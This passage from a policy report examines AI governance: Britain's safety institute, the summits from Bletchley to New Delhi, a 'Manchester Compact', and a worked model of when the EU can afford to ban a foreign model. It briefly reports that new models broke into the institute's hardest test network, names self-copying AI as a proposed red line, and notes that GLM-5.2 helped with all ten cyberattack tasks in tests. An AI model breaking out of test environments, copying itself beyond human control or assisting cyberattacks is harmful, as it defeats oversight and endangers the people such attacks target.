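That is about 5% of the institute's budget. If informative tests needed ten times as much computing, they would cost $40 million, or nearly half the budget. A rich country could still afford this, and several smaller ones could share the cost.

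Closed models normally run on the developer's chips or those of its cloud supplier, so owning more chips doesn't give an evaluator more access to these models. The evaluator does need chips to test open-weight models and do its own research. Running ten copies of Kimi K3, at 64 accelerators each, would take 640 accelerators, about an eighth of those in Isambard-AI.

Making chips costs far more. The ¥7 trillion that Rapidus expects to need would fund the institute for about 500 years, and the cost of one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories would fund it for 40 to 65 years. The institute's £66 million leaves out most of the cost of the supercomputers it shares, but even the full £1.5 billion is about a twentieth of what Rapidus expects to need.

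Good tests are harder to get than chips. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest network, and the new models broke into it in their first test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". An evaluator has to keep hiring people who can build harder tests, and many of them could earn more at a developer.

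### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain also tried to shape norms through diplomacy. It hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and other middle powers hosted the next three.

| Summit | Main agreement | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
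| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies would publish safety policies and set limits on acceptable risk | 16 companies at first, later 20 |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More countries should share in AI's benefits | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain |

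At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China also backed government testing of new models before release. But in April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute early access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it early access later that year.

The Seoul commitments had the clearest effect. Companies promised to publish their safety policies before the Paris summit, and to stop developing or releasing a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that signed had published a policy. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the two weeks before the summit, and xAI published a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies, so the deadline mattered most for companies that didn't.

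Eight companies missed the deadline, including Mistral and China's Zhipu, and no government punished them. Companies also disagree with their critics about what they promised. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and gave the model to the British institute only after release. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments, but the company said it had kept them.

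The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments has never had a clear public test, because each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. Even so, California and the EU later required the largest developers to write similar policies. The commitments probably made those laws easier to pass, since most of the companies had already agreed to the principle.

The later summits added little on frontier safety. As more countries joined, the agreements covered more subjects but committed frontier developers to less. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it thought the text didn't address national security enough. In New Delhi, companies made voluntary promises about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Both could be useful, but neither limits what a developer may release.

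### The network of institutes

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They share methods and have run joint tests. The first used a Meta model with public weights, so the members didn't need the developer's permission.

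Chatham House describes the network as loose and "not designed for political action", and considers the United States a member mainly in name. It suggests the network share information about threats and support cross-border emergency teams. This role is realistic because members can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on what to do about the results. A common method would also save companies from repeating similar tests in ten countries, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Members would need a separate political agreement before they could refuse a dangerous model together.

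### UN red lines and the Manchester Compact

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026. These would ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, such as giving it command of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human control. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments look certain to miss it.

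Chatham House (2026) argued in March that international AI governance had failed because the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation. It advised governments to prepare proposals for use after a crisis. Britain may be doing something like this. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His call followed the summer's incidents and a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in which AI probably played a part.

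The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third would help the institute most, because it could turn a favour into something developers expect to provide. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The latest budget set aside another £500 million, to be split between testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

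The first guardrail is harder to turn into a rule. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute told Burnham current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Governments could agree that humans must stay in control and still have no test that proves a developer has complied. They could make more progress by starting with incident reports and outside access, which are easier to check.

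Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids driving developers away with rules that only Britain has. But an agreement could take years, and Britain would have a stronger case abroad if it already required outside testing at home.

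Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker since September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chatham House agrees in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead through the G20, but adds that it needs the support of the United States and China. Both are members, but G20 declarations are not legally binding. When the United States boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit, the other members adopted a declaration without it. They could adopt an AI compact the same way, but it would lack the support of the government with the most power over frontier developers.

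### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are also talking about AI safety without middle powers. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi said they would reopen government talks that had stopped in 2024. The two countries made their one notable joint commitment on AI in November 2024, when they agreed, without any middle power taking part, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

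An American-Chinese agreement on frontier models could do more for safety than a declaration by everyone else, because it would cover nearly all the leading developers. But middle powers would have to accept its terms, and the two governments might care more about keeping AI from terrorists than about letting outsiders test American and Chinese models.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. In its June comment, Chatham House suggested that middle powers negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies want their customers' trust and want to avoid large disruptions. It also proposed Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places for emergency back channels if the US-China talks stall.

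Testing could give one of these countries a larger role in shaping safety norms. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits, each would want evidence that the other's developers were keeping to them, and neither would readily trust the other's testers. An institute in a third country could do some of the testing if both governments gave it access. Britain's institute is the most experienced, but China would find it hard to accept because of Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States, so Singapore or Switzerland might be a better choice.

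## Does owning compute make a regulator stronger or more lenient?

A regulator can ban a foreign model more easily if its citizens have an alternative, so a state with its own compute might be able to enforce stricter rules. But a state with its own AI industry has more to lose from strict rules, and its companies will argue against them.

### Programmable sovereignty

In *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026), a paper for the Portulans Institute, a Washington think tank, García-Herrero and Dutta argue that compute and regulation reinforce each other. They define programmable sovereignty as the power to govern AI through rules, standards and market access, backed by a deliberately small amount of hardware that a state or coalition controls itself. Most of this hardware would be pooled compute, with only enough to make the rules credible and let members recover if they lose a foreign supplier.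 They compare the hardware to a spare wheel and claim only that it makes dependence reversible, not that it ends dependence.

One paper grades seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven tools of governance. The EU leads on five of the seven tools but gets one of the two lowest grades on nine of the eleven layers. Taiwan leads in making chips but gets the lowest grade on every governance tool. The grades are the authors' own judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Based on it, the paper proposes that middle powers combine their strengths under rules agreed in advance. It acknowledges, but does not solve, the problem that a member with enough compute of its own would be tempted to keep it out of the pool.

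Their main evidence is the US cut-off of June 2026, when Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice and European law could not keep the company's models available. The cut-off shows how exposed Europe was, but the US government was not resisting a European rule, so the episode is weak evidence that a fallback would make a regulator bolder.

### When can a regulator afford to lose a model?

Suppose, to use invented figures, that access to the best model is worth 100 a year to the EU, after paying for it. A fallback would supply a share q of that value, so losing the model would cost (1 − q) × 100. Suppose too that the model breaks a safety rule, and that keeping it out of Europe would prevent harm worth 30 a year. The EU gains from carrying out a ban only if:

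30 > (1 − q) × 100

The threat of a ban is therefore credible only if q is above 0.7. At q = 0.5, the EU would lose 50 by imposing a ban to avoid harm worth 30, so the developer can ignore the threat. At q = 0.8, the EU would lose only 20, which is less than the harm it would avoid.

The example supports García-Herrero and Dutta's argument but also shows a problem with keeping the fallback small. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 would help Europe in an emergency without making this threat more credible. A small fallback makes such a threat credible only when the model is very dangerous. If the harm were 80, a q just above 0.2 would be enough.

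Leaving fines aside, even a credible threat works only if the developer's European profits exceed the cost of complying. A better fallback reduces those profits, because customers with a good alternative won't pay as much. Suppose the developer earns half of what the EU would lose from a ban:

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| EU's yearly loss from a ban | 50 | 20 |
| Is the threat credible? | No | Yes |
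| Developer's yearly profit in the EU | 25 | 10 |
| Response to a rule that costs it 5 a year | Ignores it | Complies |
| Response to a rule that costs it 15 a year | Ignores it | Leaves Europe |

When the developer leaves, the EU has protected itself but has not changed how the company trains or tests its models. A fallback therefore makes it easier to enforce rules that cost developers little, but it can't make a developer accept a rule that costs more than Europe is worth to it.

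A ban also prevents only the harm that comes from using the model in Europe. It doesn't stop a criminal elsewhere from using the same model to attack a European hospital. If a ban prevented harm worth 10 instead of 30, q would have to be above 0.9.

Europe often has a good fallback already, because American developers compete with each other. If the EU banned OpenAI's best model, most customers could move to Anthropic's or Google's, and q might be 0.95 without any European compute. A European fallback matters when all the leading developers reject the same rule, or when the US government stops them all from serving Europe.

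### American retaliation

Washington may respond to a ban with tariffs or other penalties. If T is the expected cost of that response to the EU, the condition becomes:

30 > (1 − q) × 100 + T

At q = 0.8, the threat stops being credible once T reaches 10. If T is 30 or more, even a perfect fallback doesn't make it credible. Tariffs on European cars would cost just as much no matter how many data centres Europe had.

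A fallback protects against one kind of retaliation, being cut off from other American models. But if it runs on Nvidia's chips, Washington could still refuse licences for replacement chips, and the fallback would then slowly fall behind newer models.

### What would raise q?

A fallback needs a good model and enough machines to run it. As a rough guide, q is the model's usefulness compared with the best one, multiplied by the share of demand that local data centres can serve. A model 90% as useful, with enough machines to serve 30% of demand, gives a q of 0.27. The true figure would be somewhat higher if hospitals, power grids and other important users got access first.

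More data centres would therefore raise q until there were enough to serve everyone. Domestically made chips would raise it only if foreign chips stopped arriving or cost too much.

Europe would also need people who can run the models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. In Western Europe and Israel, 27% of developers named maintenance as an obstacle, and the same share named hosting and scaling. Another 25% named infrastructure costs, and only 18% said the models weren't good enough. The differences are small, but they suggest that a government could raise q by training engineers and preparing software as well as by buying chips.

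Europe can run open-weight models from any country on local machines, so the quality of its fallback depends largely on how far these models trail the best closed ones.

### The gap between open and closed models

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at 93 days on 3 December, when the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

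Most other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier are higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in early 2026 at four months for general ability and six to seven months for hacking. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model released in June with an OpenAI model from the previous December.

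*How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the AI test WeirdML, combines results from 17 benchmarks. It counts the months between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The gap was much larger on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
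| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may train their models on questions like those in public tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and the closed models compared with it all scored at least 97% on one public set of competition mathematics problems. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. The gap may look larger than it is, though, because outside companies often run the open models in private tests, and their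 servers may have technical faults.

q measures value, so it can't be read directly from a gap in months. Mozilla estimates that a lead of about four months lets closed models handle tasks roughly 1.7 times as long. The fallback would then fail mainly on tasks that are too long for it but not for the best model. On professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

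Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business so large. The usefulness of the best open models could well be above 0.7 already for ordinary office work and programming, though it is probably lower for finding security flaws. Europe could therefore get most of the benefit of a fallback without training a model or making a chip, as long as it had enough machines and people to run an open model.

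### The risks of an open fallback

The best open models are mostly Chinese. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Europe's fallback would therefore improve only while China kept publishing new open models. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

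Open models also have weaker safeguards, and the AI Security Institute warns that users can remove them altogether. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved helping to build working cyberattacks. If the EU banned a closed model because its safeguards were too weak, people could switch to an open model that is easier to misuse.

In the worked example, suppose the fallback caused half of the harm the ban was meant to prevent. The ban would then be worth 15 instead of 30, and q would have to be above 0.85. The EU could reduce misuse by limiting the fallback to public services and approved companies, but q would fall because fewer people could use it.

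### How domestic developers influenced the AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules. According to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued in a joint paper that the danger lay in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, as Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*.

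Two young companies had pressed for this change. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, had put its EU relations in the hands of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who knew President Macron well. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), O played a key role in persuading the French government. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In Germany, the model developer Aleph Alpha put similar pressure on the government there.

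An earlier proposal would have made the codes binding only on the largest companies, most of them American. According to The Decoder, the three governments also feared that this would make people trust smaller European providers less, so they wanted the codes to be open to companies of every size.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) believes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". It campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had reason to emphasise their role, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also attributed the three governments' U-turn to pressure from domestic AI companies. It is harder to say how much the two companies added to the lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests. Unlike the American companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha could argue that strict rules would destroy Europe's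 chance of having its own developers.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final act has binding duties and fines for general-purpose models, so the Corporate Europe Observatory's description of those models as "largely exempted" is an exaggeration. But the Commission's compromise during the negotiations was weaker than Parliament's proposal, and the strictest duties apply above a compute threshold that no European model had reached at the time.

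Mistral and Aleph Alpha did not become the independent European champions their supporters had hoped for. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in the company. Later that year, Aleph Alpha turned away from building large language models.

### Pressure since 2025

Domestic pressure has not always worked. European companies lobbied again in July 2025, when more than 40 chief executives, including those of Mistral and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission let the duties for general-purpose models take effect on schedule that August, and the 2026 amendments left them in place.

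American companies lobbied hard too. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* covers a report on how they tried to weaken the Code of Practice. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the groups behind that report, describes a confidential paper in which Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach". A state without its own AI companies would still face such pressure, but would find it easier to resist because fewer of its voters' jobs would be at stake.

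Europe's AI and chip industries have also become more closely linked. In September 2025 ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11% of the company, so ASML now has a financial interest in the rules for model developers.

To add this pressure to the worked example, suppose q is 0.8 and the safety rule would also cost a European developer 15 a year. If the EU gives that loss full weight, enforcing the rule costs it 20 + 15 = 35, more than the 30 it gains. The domestic developer may have helped raise q to 0.8, but its potential loss also makes the regulator less willing to act.

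Public data centres running open models create less of this conflict, because no European company loses money when the rules for training new models become stricter. Their operators may still lobby for cheap electricity and quick permits. A regulator that wants a fallback mainly to strengthen its position therefore has a good reason to choose public data centres and open models over a national champion.

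### Would a European developer add to the race?

A pooled European developer might raise q further than open models can, but it could also make frontier development more dangerous. Leicht says that AI safety organisations have mostly hesitated to support European compute and frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the race. He also opposes such a project, but because he considers it a bad investment, and he thinks the fear of racing is a poor reason to oppose it.

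The fear has some basis. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how a government that judges its AI programme against a rival's may start an arms race, in which each side also tries to damage the other's data centres and supplies. Their model is a diagram of possible causes and effects that they have not tested with data. It also concerns strategic adversaries, and Europe and the United States are not strategic adversaries.

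A new developer could add risk even without provoking anyone. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that each of six frontier developers has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then 11.4%. A seventh developer with the same risk would raise it to 13.2%, and a much safer one, with a risk of 0.5%, would still raise it to 11.9%. The safer developer would lower the overall risk only if it also made the others careful enough to cut their risk from 2% to about 1.9% each.

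A careful public developer might achieve that small improvement by publishing its safety methods or by showing that outside tests need not delay a release much. But others would take its example seriously only if it were close to the frontier, and by then it would also be a serious competitor. A developer well behind the frontier would add little to the race but have little influence over the leaders.

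Supporters of a public developer can reply that governments could set stricter terms for it than for a private company, such as requiring outside tests before each release, publishing its incident reports and giving an independent body the power to stop training. García-Herrero and Dutta want coalition members to agree on testing and audits before they invest in shared infrastructure, and the same agreement could also bind a public developer. Agreeing first makes sense because governments have the most control before they have paid.

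But García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that governments often fail to enforce the conditions they attach to industrial funding. After spending billions, ministers would want a competitive model and would see a strict safety test as another reason for falling behind.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics argued that promotion had weakened its oversight. A European AI developer would need a similar separation between its funders and those who can stop a release. The AI Office would be the obvious regulator, but it is part of the European Commission, which is also promoting the gigafactories.
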